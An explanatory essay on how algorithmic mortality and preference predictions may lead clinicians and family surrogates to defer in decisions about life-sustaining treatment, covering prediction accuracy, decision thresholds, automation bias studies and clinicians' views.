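# Whether algorithmic predictions make clinicians and families defer in moral decisions about care

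## Predictions in decisions about life-sustaining treatment

Life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator, is treatment without which doctors expect the patient to die. The decision to start, withhold or stop it depends partly on the patient's chances and partly on a value judgment about what a longer life would be worth to the patient, given the pain and disability it could involve. Hospitals increasingly have a statistical or AI model's prediction of those chances, expressed as a number or category, such as a 30% chance of surviving six months. Intensive care units have used risk scores since the 1980s, and by 2024 about seven in ten US hospitals had some form of predictive AI in their electronic records.

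Researchers and ethicists disagree about how these predictions affect the people who read them. A doctor or relative can weigh a prediction as one piece of evidence or let it replace their own judgement, even about which outcomes are acceptable. A numerical prediction may also make it harder for others to object.

### Three decisions and who makes them

Suppose an adult is in intensive care after a severe brain injury, unconscious and dependent on a ventilator. If the team withdraws the ventilator, the patient will probably die. A surrogate, usually a relative, must decide on the patient's behalf. The American Medical Association (AMA) says in its code of ethics that the surrogate should be whomever the patient appointed in advance or, failing that, a family member or other close associate. Doctors should help the surrogate apply substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient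 would have chosen. The surrogate can draw on any advance directive, and on the patient's views about how to live and attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. If nobody knows or can reasonably infer the patient's values, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests, weighing the pain of the treatment, its likely benefit, the impairments it may leave and the quality of life as the patient would experience it.

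English law gives relatives less power. Unless the patient has appointed an attorney, the clinicians decide in the patient's best interests after consulting the family. Even an attorney can consent to or refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly says so, as the legal publisher LAG points out.

An extremely premature baby has never had preferences, so substituted judgement cannot apply and the decision rests on the baby's best interests. Parents and doctors must decide, often before the birth, whether to resuscitate and start intensive care or to keep the baby comfortable. British units have a national framework for this, the British Association of Perinatal Medicine's *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2026). Under it, clinicians first estimate the chance that the baby, if treated, will either die or survive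 with severe impairment, which covers an IQ below 55, severe cerebral palsy, blindness and profound hearing loss. They should not offer intensive care if that chance is above 90%, and should provide it, at least at first, if the chance is below 50%. Between the two figures, the baby's best interests are uncertain, and the parents' wishes should inform a joint decision.

The third decision is whether to open a conversation about the goals of care, meaning what a seriously ill patient wants treatment to achieve. Patients can often still speak for themselves at this stage. Clinicians judge whether and when to raise the subject, and most of the mortality tools now in hospitals are used to help with this judgment. Clinicians can also make it without an algorithm. In *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, set at two National Health Service hospital sites in the UK, clinicians asked themselves whether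 they would be surprised if the patient died within 12 months. They then invited the patients they had identified, who were free to decline.

### What a probability means for one patient

A prediction about an individual patient is based on data from a group. Fischer, Brothers and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine*, illustrate this with APACHE II, a score from 0 to 71 that intensive care units calculate on the day of admission from age, temperature, blood pressure and other routine measurements. The risk of death for a given score is the death rate among earlier patients with that score. A 30% chance of survival therefore means that about 30 in 100 earlier patients with similar measurements survived. The current patient will either live or die, and may differ from those earlier patients in ways that nobody measured.

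Survival rates depend on which babies are counted. According to BAPM, about 8% of babies born at 22 weeks who are alive at the start of labour survive to leave the neonatal unit. The rate is 10% among live births, 20% among babies who receive survival-focused care and 30% among those admitted to a neonatal unit. Parents deciding whether to attempt treatment need the 20% figure. The two lower figures include babies whom nobody tried to save, so a doctor who quoted 8% as the chance of survival with treatment would be counting past decisions not to treat as evidence against treatment.

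A prediction also depends on what care the patient is assumed to get. Kwok, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool*, built an online calculator from the records of 25,902 premature babies in England and Wales. For a boy born at 24 weeks and weighing 600 grams, whose mother had no steroids before the birth and who was born in a hospital without neonatal intensive care, it gives a 70% risk of death. With a full course of steroids and an intensive care unit on site, the risk is 45%. The difference is not necessarily the effect of the steroids and the unit, because the model only compares groups of babies, and mothers who reach the right hospital in time for steroids may differ from the rest in other ways. The narrow interval around the first figure, 67% to 72%, expresses uncertainty about the average for babies like this one,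 and the outcome for any single baby is far less certain.

A model's quality depends on two separate properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) defines the AUROC as the probability that the model ranks a patient who goes on to have the outcome above one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of death will die.

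A model can rank babies correctly by risk and still get the size of the risk wrong. When Kwok and colleagues ran an earlier model from 2013 on recent births, it ranked babies about as well as their own model did (AUROC 0.758 against 0.746), but it badly overstated the risk. According to their calibration figure, it would have predicted a risk of roughly 37% for a baby whose true risk was about 20%. Survival had improved over the years, which may explain the overestimate.

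Whether a prediction needs to be calibrated or only to rank patients well depends on the decision. A clinic choosing which twenty patients to talk to first needs only a good ranking, but a family weighing a 20% chance of recovery needs that figure to be accurate. A tool built for ranking can be mistaken for one that gives accurate probabilities. The End of Life Care Index from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, runs from 0 to 100 and resembles a percentage, but Epic does not offer it as a calibrated risk. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, 2025) reports that Epic set the high-risk mark at 45 so that about a quarter of the patients above it would die within a year. Among Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer, 38% of those at or above the mark died. A doctor who read a score of 60 as a 60% risk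 of death would be substantially wrong in either population.

### From a number to a decision

APACHE II and the premature-baby calculators make outcome predictions, which forecast what will happen to the patient. A preference prediction forecasts what a patient who cannot decide would have chosen. A recommendation names an action, and someone has to add a value judgement to get there from an outcome prediction.

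Some simple arithmetic shows where that judgement enters. Suppose that continuing treatment brings a benefit B with probability p and a burden C otherwise, and count stopping as zero. The expected value of continuing is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the chance of a good outcome below which a given person would stop treatment. If p = 0.2, a family that considers the benefit of recovery nine times as large as the harm to the patient of a failed attempt (B = 9, C = 1) has a threshold of 0.1 and continues treatment. Another family gives the benefit and the harm equal weight, so its threshold is 0.5 and it stops. Both families accept the model's prediction and neither has made a factual mistake, but they set different thresholds. A better model that moved p from 0.2 to 0.3 would change neither decision.

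In the BAPM risk bands, a risk above 90% means a chance of a good outcome below 0.1, and a risk under 50% means a chance above 0.5. The framework in effect lets parents act on any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 and overrides them outside that range. The two families above would have thresholds exactly at the ends of the range. This may well be a reasonable limit on what parents can choose for a baby, but it is a moral limit that no amount of survival data could establish.

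The formula is a simplification. Survivors' outcomes vary, and families can disagree about whether a given disability is part of the benefit or a burden, so defining the "good outcome" in p involves values. BAPM groups severe impairment with death, whereas the calculator from Kwok and colleagues predicts only death.

Hospital alerts also contain thresholds. Flagging every patient above some risk of death reflects someone's judgment about how many unnecessary conversations are acceptable to avoid missing a necessary one. A low threshold makes sense for that purpose because an unneeded conversation does little harm, but it would make no sense as a guide to withdrawing a ventilator. Alerts do not usually display the reasoning behind their thresholds.

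### The Riyadh program

One piece of software in the 1990s, the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, was designed to go all the way from forecast to recommendation. According to Fischer and colleagues, its developers built it in England using patient data from Riyadh. It combined clinical measurements with a score for the intensity of treatment and nursing, which stood in for cost, to produce a "cost-performance profile". This profile was meant to suggest when the expense of a therapy was out of proportion to the patient's chance of surviving. In the terms of the formula, the program supplied its own C and included cost in it, although cost appears in neither of the AMA standards for surrogates.

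After German intensive care units introduced the program, doctors, professional societies, ethicists and politicians argued publicly over what critics called the "death computer". The developers urged extreme caution with any system that predicts death, but they also maintained that treating patients with a hopeless prognosis wasted resources and demoralised nurses and relatives. René Chang, one of the main developers, defended the software as the start of a deliberation. When it predicted death, staff should check the data for errors, then try any remaining treatment that might make a substantial difference, and discuss withdrawing treatment with relatives and colleagues only if the patient did not improve. This procedure is more careful than the nickname suggests, but it involves the family only after the program has predicted death and the doctors have nothing left to try.

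The program failed because it was not accurate enough. Its reputation rested on a figure of 99.9%, and its developers had found no false predictions of death. Other investigators found that up to 41% of the patients whose deaths it predicted survived, and a German study found that experienced clinicians were at least as good at prognosis. These studies compared forecasts with survival, so they do not establish how often doctors followed the program. Fischer and colleagues argue that the ethical problem would have remained even if the forecasts had been perfect, because staff would still have needed to know the patient's values and would have had to justify rejecting a number that looked objective. Much of the current concern is about these problems and about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

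### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

*Improving Prediction of Survival for Extremely Premature Infants* (Li, Mullin and Elkin, 2024) reports that many US clinicians begin counselling for premature babies with a calculator from the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). Its five inputs are gestational age, estimated weight, sex, steroids before birth, and whether the baby is a twin or other multiple. NICHD presents outcomes for babies born at its research centres between 2006 and 2012, and warns against making the tool the only basis for a decision. BAPM accepts that calculators may help if they use the most recent data and the right denominator, but births from 2012 or earlier are hardly recent. Kwok and colleagues write that no earlier mortality model is in routine clinical use for individual predictions, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' account.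 Perhaps the two papers differ on what counts as "routine", since a website that a doctor consults before meeting the parents is unlikely to appear in a hospital's inventory of tools.

Predictions about adult patients mostly come through the electronic record. Epic had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, and its End of Life Care Index is probably the mortality score with the widest reach. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.76 for the index, compared with an average of 0.89 in Epic's own figures. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies had largely tested its first-generation models. But the newer validated model it cited was for sepsis, so the reply does little to support the end-of-life score.

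Some health systems have built their own models. Stanford has used one for cancer patients since 2020, and in Gensheimer's comparison it ranked patients better than Epic's index did, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.73. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center has a model that identifies patients with more than a 30% risk of dying within 90 days, and researchers there used it to select patients from 21 hospitals for *Characterizing the Documentation of Time-Limited Trials in Goals of Care Notes*. Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025) combined AI risk estimates with clinician training and person-to-person messages to prompt conversations about goals of care. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* describes a University of Missouri system that alerted staff when a patient's score passed 50%. The system was much worse at telling higher-risk patients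 from lower-risk ones in use than in development, and the university withdrew it after 16 months.

Epic is developing a more general forecasting model, Curiosity. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes training the model on the records of 118 million patients to predict the next event in a medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. The model simulates possible futures for a patient and estimates an event's probability as the share of those futures in which it occurs. Epic planned to give researchers access from February 2026 and to have each use evaluated separately before the model enters daily care.

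Unlike the Riyadh program, these tools don't produce a verdict on cost, but hospitals still have institutional reasons for adopting them. In April 2026 a hospital group in Buffalo, New York, introduced an Epic module called Life Index as part of an initiative on length of stay. In *Three New Epic Tools to Support Length of Stay Improvements*, Filadora, Snyder and Donaldson (2026) told staff that they could hover over the index to see a patient's risk of dying within a year. They also told staff not to give patients a "chance of dying" message and to discuss palliative care options and the patient's goals instead. There are humane reasons for that instruction, but it also means that the number can influence which options a doctor raises, and how, without the patient and family knowing there is a number to question.

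## What counts as deferring to a prediction

Deferring to a prediction means letting it replace one's own assessment rather than weighing it as one piece of evidence. Philosophers first drew this distinction for human experts, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends it to AI. On one view, the output of a reliable system should replace a user's own reasons for a belief. Lange prefers the view that the user should weigh the output together with those reasons.

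Nobody can watch a person weigh reasons, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the person would have reached a different answer if their own evidence had been different. A doctor has deferred if they would have given a family the same figure whatever that morning's examination had shown.

The line is not perfectly sharp. Under Lange's rule, users defer to the system unless the question lies outside its validated domain, it shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider. A doctor who follows this rule will usually end up with the tool's number, as will a doctor who never checks anything. Their answers will differ only for unusual patients.

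### One family meeting in five versions

The patient from the previous section is unconscious and on a ventilator. Based on bedside observation alone, the doctor would estimate his chance of living at home again within six months at 40%, partly because his reflexes have improved since admission. The hospital's tool uses only measurements from the day of admission and gives 10%. The doctor tells the patient's daughter, who is his surrogate, that the chance is about 20%, and recommends withdrawing the ventilator. She agrees. An observer would record much the same events in each of the following versions of this case.

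Suppose first that the doctor defers. After seeing the tool's 10% figure, the doctor stops thinking about the reflexes and privately accepts the figure, but tells the daughter 20% to soften the news. The doctor would have told her the same thing if the reflexes had not improved.

A doctor who updates rationally can arrive at the same 20%. This doctor reasons that the tool is based on thousands of patients and a clinical impression on a few dozen, but that the tool cannot take the reflexes into account. Without the improvement, this doctor would have given a lower estimate.

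Anchoring occurs when the first number a person sees draws their own estimate towards it. Here the doctor sees the 10% on the screen before forming a view, starts from that figure and adjusts upwards for the reflexes, but not far enough. The doctor's own reasons still affect the estimate, and the number can influence it even if it carries no authority. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people who saw a rigged wheel stop at 10 guessed that 25% of African countries belonged to the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

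Researchers sometimes apply the word "deferring" to behaviour that looks more like updating. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, and arranged the practice rounds to match. In the main task, its accuracy was around 60%. Participants with the model did worse than unaided ones whenever it was wrong, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins objects that the participants could have avoided those errors only by ignoring information they had good reason to believe, and that they did much better than unaided participants when the model was right. The objection seems correct, because the experimenters had misled the participants about the model's accuracy.

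In another version, the doctor follows the score without believing it. The doctor still thinks the chance is 40%, but recommends stopping treatment because the hospital reviews cases in which staff continued despite a low score, and the doctor does not want to defend this one. Without the review, the doctor would hold the same belief but recommend continuing treatment.

Finally, the doctor may have decided on withdrawal before opening the tool, perhaps convinced that the patient would hate to live with the likely disability. The doctor then cites the 10% as support, but would not have mentioned a prediction of 60%. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes similar behavior in US criminal courts, where judges at pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*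 (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That may also be selective use, or it may be sensible, since a middling score gives little information about a family. Because people can cite scores selectively, a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is poor evidence that the scores caused the decisions.

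### The weight of advice

Most experiments on advice ask a person for an estimate, show them someone else's and let them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a doctor lowers an estimate from 40% to 20% after seeing the tool's 10%, the weight given to the tool is (20 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.67. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the tool, and 1 means the doctor fully adopted its figure.

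No value proves deference by itself. The formula contains only the numbers a person states, and the deferring doctor and the updating doctor both state 20%. A high weight can also be the right one. Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Suppose that neither the doctor nor the tool has a constant bias, and that their random errors are independent, with variances D and T. If the doctor gives the tool a weight of w, the combined estimate has an error variance of (1 − w)²D + w²T, which is smallest when

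w = D / (D + T).

If the doctor and the tool are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. Moving halfway to the tool's prediction then halves the error variance. The doctor's weight of 0.67 would be best if the doctor's error variance were twice the tool's.

People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. These averages can hide very different behaviour. An average of 50% could come from a group in which everyone compromises, or from one in which half the people ignore the advice and half adopt it completely.

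In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and to do so again two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In the final answers, the model's estimate had a weight of about 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of about 0.55. The researchers interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect, but these weights are also close to the best policy for combining two equally accurate sources.

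The assumption that the doctor's and the tool's errors are independent is hard to justify in a hospital, because both often rely on the same blood tests. Both may also have learnt from earlier patients whose teams withdrew the ventilator early, which would make both too pessimistic. Averaging their predictions would not remove that shared bias, and agreement between them would offer little reassurance.

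Averaging also works better for two noisy readings of one quantity than for two separate bodies of evidence about whether a patient will recover. Suppose half of all such patients recover, the doctor's observations alone would justify an estimate of 40%, and the tool's data alone would justify 10%. If the two sets of evidence are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds: 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/27, or a chance of about 7%. The doctor would then be right to go below the tool's figure, which gives a weight of advice of 1.1.

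The formula also has practical faults. A doctor who starts at 12%, sees 10% and ends at 9% has a weight of 1.5, although the estimate has barely changed. Researchers often reduce values above 1 to 1, which can mask the true size of the effect, as Rosbach and colleagues point out. If the doctor's first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so it cannot measure the effect of a tool that only makes a doctor more certain.

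Researchers therefore need a benchmark to identify excessive reliance. One benchmark is the same advice from a human. Researchers could show some doctors the 10% as a model's prediction and others the same 10% as an experienced colleague's, with the same stated track record. If doctors shifted more in response to the model's prediction, they would be responding to something besides its accuracy. Equal shifts would not rule out deference, because people can defer to colleagues too. The other benchmark is advice that researchers know is wrong.

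### Automation bias

Automation bias, which means following an automated output despite available information that contradicts it, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, someone mistypes a blood pressure, the tool gives 10% as a result, and the doctor recommends withdrawing treatment even though the correct reading is in the chart. An omission error is missing something the system failed to flag, as when a dying patient's score stays below the alert level and nobody asks what the patient wants.

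Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe for invented patients with correct alerts, faulty alerts or, as a control, no alerts. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The researchers had told the students to double-check the alerts against a built-in reference, where they could look up any drug.

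| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The faulty system gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one. The rise from 49% to 78% is the important result for omission, because the students had the same patient details and the same reference in both conditions. It suggests that many of them stopped checking for themselves once they believed the system was doing it. Practising doctors may check more than students do. The table also shows how much a correct system helped, so the net effect on patients would depend on how often the alerts were faulty.

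Among the pathology experts, Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 readings out of 560 (about 7%) in which a correct first judgement became wrong after faulty AI advice. Another 29 went from wrong to right. The 560 include readings for which the AI was right, so the rate among readings with faulty advice must be higher. But some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and nobody did the second reading without AI to show how often.

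Following wrong advice can be reasonable if the source is usually right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition, which counts every accepted error as over-reliance, leads to contradictions because researchers can diagnose over-reliance in people who would have scored better by following the AI more often. The paper defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from one's own. A person over-relies if that probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. The paper also distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

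An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separation matters. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which works out at 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They look deferential if we count only the AI errors they accepted, about six in ten, but they also rejected more than a quarter of its correct advice. Their main problem was telling good advice from bad, and urging them to trust the AI less would not have fixed it.

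Outcome predictions are harder to test in this way than prescriptions. If a patient given a 10% chance of going home does go home, the prediction was not necessarily wrong. Researchers can plant a mistyped input or alter the figure, but they cannot tell from one patient's outcome whether the doctor should have overruled the tool.

### Facts, values and silence

So far this section has discussed the risk to the doctor's estimate of the patient's chances. The daughter's decision also depends on her threshold for continuing treatment. Suppose that before the meeting she believes her father has a 40% chance and her threshold is 30%, so she wants to continue. A prediction of 10% can lead her to agree to withdrawal in three ways.

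| | Chance she believes | Her threshold | What she favours | What she tells the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | 40% | 30% | Continue | Continue |
| Factual deference | 10% | 30% | Stop | Stop |
| Moral deference | 40% | 50% | Stop | Stop |
| Social route | 40% | 30% | Continue | Stop |

Factual deference means accepting a prediction about what is likely to happen. The daughter adopts the tool's 10% estimate and applies her own values to it. If the tool is accurate, her decision may well serve those values better than one based on her original hope.

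Moral deference is deference about what ought to be done or which outcomes are acceptable. For example, a daughter deciding about her father's care might see every chance below 50% shown in red and take the colour to mean that such a chance is not worth pursuing. A cut-off that somebody chose, possibly for a quite different purpose, has then replaced her own judgement about her father's life. She can also change her threshold without deferring. If the doctor explains what severe disability involves and she thinks again about what her father could bear, she has reconsidered her values for a reason.

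The boundary between factual and moral deference is less clear when the prediction is about a patient's preferences. For a daughter deciding on her father's behalf, "He would have refused" is a factual claim, but under substituted judgement his wishes determine what she should do. If she accepts the claim without question, very little of the moral decision is left for her to make.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that a risk figure, even without a recommendation, can change how people weigh risk when making decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) recruited 2,140 lay participants online to consider either criminal defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home-improvement loans. Some participants estimated risks and others made the decisions. Within each group, some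 saw an algorithm's risk figure, so the researchers could compare decisions with and without the algorithm at the same level of perceived risk. In the loans task, participants who saw the figure were more cautious at every level of risk, and this change alone cut lending by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%.

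Better or worse estimates alone can't explain either change, so people were also weighing risk differently. This need not have been full deference, since a number on the screen may simply have kept them thinking about risk. Green and Chen also had to infer the deciders' perceived risk from other people's estimates, because asking the deciders directly would have drawn their attention to risk. We don't know whether relatives at a bedside would react like online participants judging strangers.

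On the social route, the daughter still thinks that her father has a 40% chance and that 30% would be enough. But she stops objecting, because she cannot explain what is wrong with the calculation and everyone else in the room seems to accept it. Strictly, this is outward compliance rather than deference, as with the doctor who feared a review, because nothing has replaced her assessment. It still matters, because the team withdraws the ventilator without hearing the view of the person who may know the patient best.

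### What the dispute turns on

Evidence about one of these routes does not settle the others. Doctors who barely revise their estimates may still find it harder to argue against a number, and families who accept a forecast completely may hold firmly to their values. The general worry about deference therefore breaks down into four questions:

- Do beliefs move further than the accuracy of the prediction warrants? Answering this takes estimates from before and after, and a benchmark for how far they should have moved.
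- Does treatment move? A large change in belief may leave the decision as it was, while a small one that crosses the family's threshold may end a life.
- Do values move? The useful comparison is between people who believe the same chance, some of whom have seen a prediction and some of whom have not.
- Does dissent become costly? A record of the final decision cannot answer this, because reluctant agreement and real agreement look the same in the notes. Researchers would need to know what people thought privately as well as what they said in the room.

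## Two opposed views: predictions displace judgement, or are mostly discounted

Ethicists who worry about predictions tend to picture an exhausted doctor or relative who sees a number and stops thinking. People who build and study prediction tools often complain that clinicians ignore the tools. Both sides can cite clinicians' accounts of their own work, and quite a few clinicians report both deferring to predictions and ignoring them.

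### Why a number might displace judgement

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, describe a woman with sepsis who has spent almost a week on a ventilator and whose kidneys are about to fail. Her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis, and they are trying to recall any conversation that would indicate what she would want. A proposed AI tool, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), would predict her preference from her emails, social media posts and past medical decisions. It would appeal to the family and staff because it gives a direct, quantitative answer to a morally and emotionally hard choice. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that families and clinicians would treat that answer as final. Clinicians might also feel legally bound by a prediction of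 the patient's own choice, even if the tool's designers had meant it only as an aid, because courts have ranked substituted judgement above best interests where both are possible.

A family given an outcome prediction must still decide what level of risk would change its choice about care. But someone who has barely slept for a week may not notice that this decision remains, particularly if the screen shows "high risk" instead of a percentage.

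Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the P4, which they proposed. They point out that surrogates are already under this strain and often get the patient's wishes wrong, and suggest that a surrogate might take comfort in a prediction based on information about their own relative. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a preference predictor. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, so they seem to expect to stay in charge of such a tool. It is easier to be confident of this in an interview than when a surrogate has a prediction and a doctor is waiting for a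 decision.

Finding comfort in a prediction is consistent with either view, since it could comfort a daughter by confirming what she already thought or by sparing her the need to think. In Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues' own example, the family resists the prediction. The children doubt that dialysis will help, but the P4 predicts that their mother would want it, and they struggle to see how Facebook posts from three years ago apply to her present condition. The prediction makes their situation more painful but does not replace their judgement.

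Numbers can also look impartial. Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, ran 16 simulated meetings at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway, where specialists planned treatment for real past patients with bowel cancer. In half the meetings, they had a machine-learning model that sorts patients into four groups by risk of dying within a year of surgery. Twelve of the 28 participants were interviewed afterwards. All twelve saw more standardised treatment as the main advantage of decision support, and several complained that decisions currently depend on who happens to attend. One said emotions matter with patients but are "just noise" in a planning meeting. Another mimicked colleagues who feel sorry for a patient and mention his holiday home in Provence.

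The holiday home illustrates the first camp's worry. It does not affect the risk of surgery, but it may greatly affect how much risk the patient would accept. If the people at a meeting come to treat only the risk group as objective, they may stop discussing facts like this without ever deciding to.

The opposing view is that clinicians are less impressed by the objectivity of these tools than proponents of the first view assume. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. In interviews with 11 clinicians, an emergency doctor complained that much of the recorded vital-sign data was garbage. Where a prediction does displace a clinician's judgement, that judgement may also have been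 poor. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 cancer clinicians about a model that predicts death within six months. A social worker hoped it would temper the optimism of oncologists who grow attached to a patient and find it hard to say that no treatment is left.

A prediction can also relieve the people making a decision of some responsibility for it. One oncologist in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study wanted data from a machine about the individual patient to help explain to families why it was reasonable not to offer chemotherapy. Clinicians in the study also said that the objectivity of a prediction would ease their distress over planning treatment at the end of life. That relief may be harmless, or even good for patients if it leads to a conversation the doctor would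 otherwise have put off. But it also gives doctors a motive to rely on the prediction that is unrelated to its accuracy.

The law could give doctors another motive to defer. Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, argue that if a patient comes to harm after a doctor overrides a system's recommendation, the doctor's decision will come under scrutiny. They are writing about diagnostic systems and Singapore's negligence law, and they note that such cases had not yet been tested in court. They also insist that doctors remain legally and morally responsible for whatever they decide, which suggests that a doctor who follows the system should have no better defence than one who overrides it. In decisions about life-sustaining treatment, though, a doctor who overrides a low score is more exposed to blame. If the doctor continues treatment and the patient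 dies after weeks of suffering, everyone can see what happened, whereas if the doctor follows the score and withdraws treatment, nobody can show that the patient would have recovered.

García Abejas argues in *Can Prognosis Colonise the Present?* that algorithms can identify a patient as approaching death before clinicians can see it and before the patient is emotionally ready to hear it. Families and clinicians may then adjust their expectations to the prediction without realising it. This worry is subtler than the one about strain, because people receive the prediction before they have formed their own view and never decide to obey it.

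But an early forecast also gives people more time to reflect. García Abejas accepts that referrals to palliative care often come too late and that identifying patients earlier may help. A social worker told Krishnamurthy and colleagues that many Chinese immigrant patients ask for a definite number because they want to prepare properly for the funeral and speak to relatives first. Designers can also partly control the order in which people see information. Darla and colleagues showed mock alerts to 11 interviewees, and ten preferred a version that let them opt in to the recommendation. The versions differed in several ways, so this is only weak evidence about which feature they liked.

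The last premise is that people cannot easily question a prediction. Lysaght and colleagues write that even software engineers cannot decipher some machine-learning techniques. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the same problem for cancer clinicians. They know which variables matter most in a simple risk score, but cannot see much of this in a machine-learning model. A doctor who suspects that the model has overlooked something therefore has no way to check, and the difficulty is even greater for a relative who feels obliged to disprove the figure before objecting.

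Lysaght and colleagues offer a partial answer by pointing out that doctors use X-ray machines without understanding the engineering, as long as they know how well the machines perform and where they fail. This seems right for deciding whether to trust a tool in general, but it helps less when a doctor needs to know whether a prediction for one patient already accounts for this morning's improvement. An explanation of the prediction could tell the doctor that, but it might also make deference more likely. In Darla and colleagues' survey, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its outputs increases their trust in it. An explanation that makes a wrong prediction sound plausible could therefore do more harm than no explanation.

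### What clinicians say about over-reliance

In every group that researchers have asked, clinicians have raised the worry that predictions will displace judgement. Penn LDI describes interviews with 29 clinicians, 19 of them doctors, who treat cancer in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They thought mortality predictions would be useful, mainly as a prompt to start a conversation about the end of life. One doctor admitted that doctors can fool themselves into thinking a patient is doing well. But the clinicians also feared that colleagues would come to rely on the algorithm more than on clinical intuition. One expected to be less present for patients because the algorithm would be "doing my work for me".

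The survey closest to decisions about life-sustaining treatment is *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, in which Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues questioned only 38 people who work in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Their most common concern was over-reliance, cited by 87%. Yet 65% thought AI tools could help in discussions about withdrawing treatment or the goals of care, and 39% saw a benefit in supporting less experienced clinicians, who are presumably the most likely to defer.

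In a much larger survey, *Chinese Oncologists' Perspectives on Integrating AI into Clinical Practice*, 71% of 228 oncologists were concerned that over-reliance on AI would weaken doctors' skills in diagnosis and treatment. Only seven had no concerns about AI. A doctor who can no longer make a good forecast unaided has nothing to weigh the tool's forecast against. An intensive care doctor told Darla and colleagues that physical examination skills had already eroded in a similar way, and more so among younger colleagues.

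One clinician interviewed by Bräuner and colleagues worried that people who work with a system every day become less likely to question it. Another feared that a high predicted risk would worry the team too much, so that surgeons would operate on too few patients. The interviewees repeatedly said they needed to be free to disagree with the model without repercussions.

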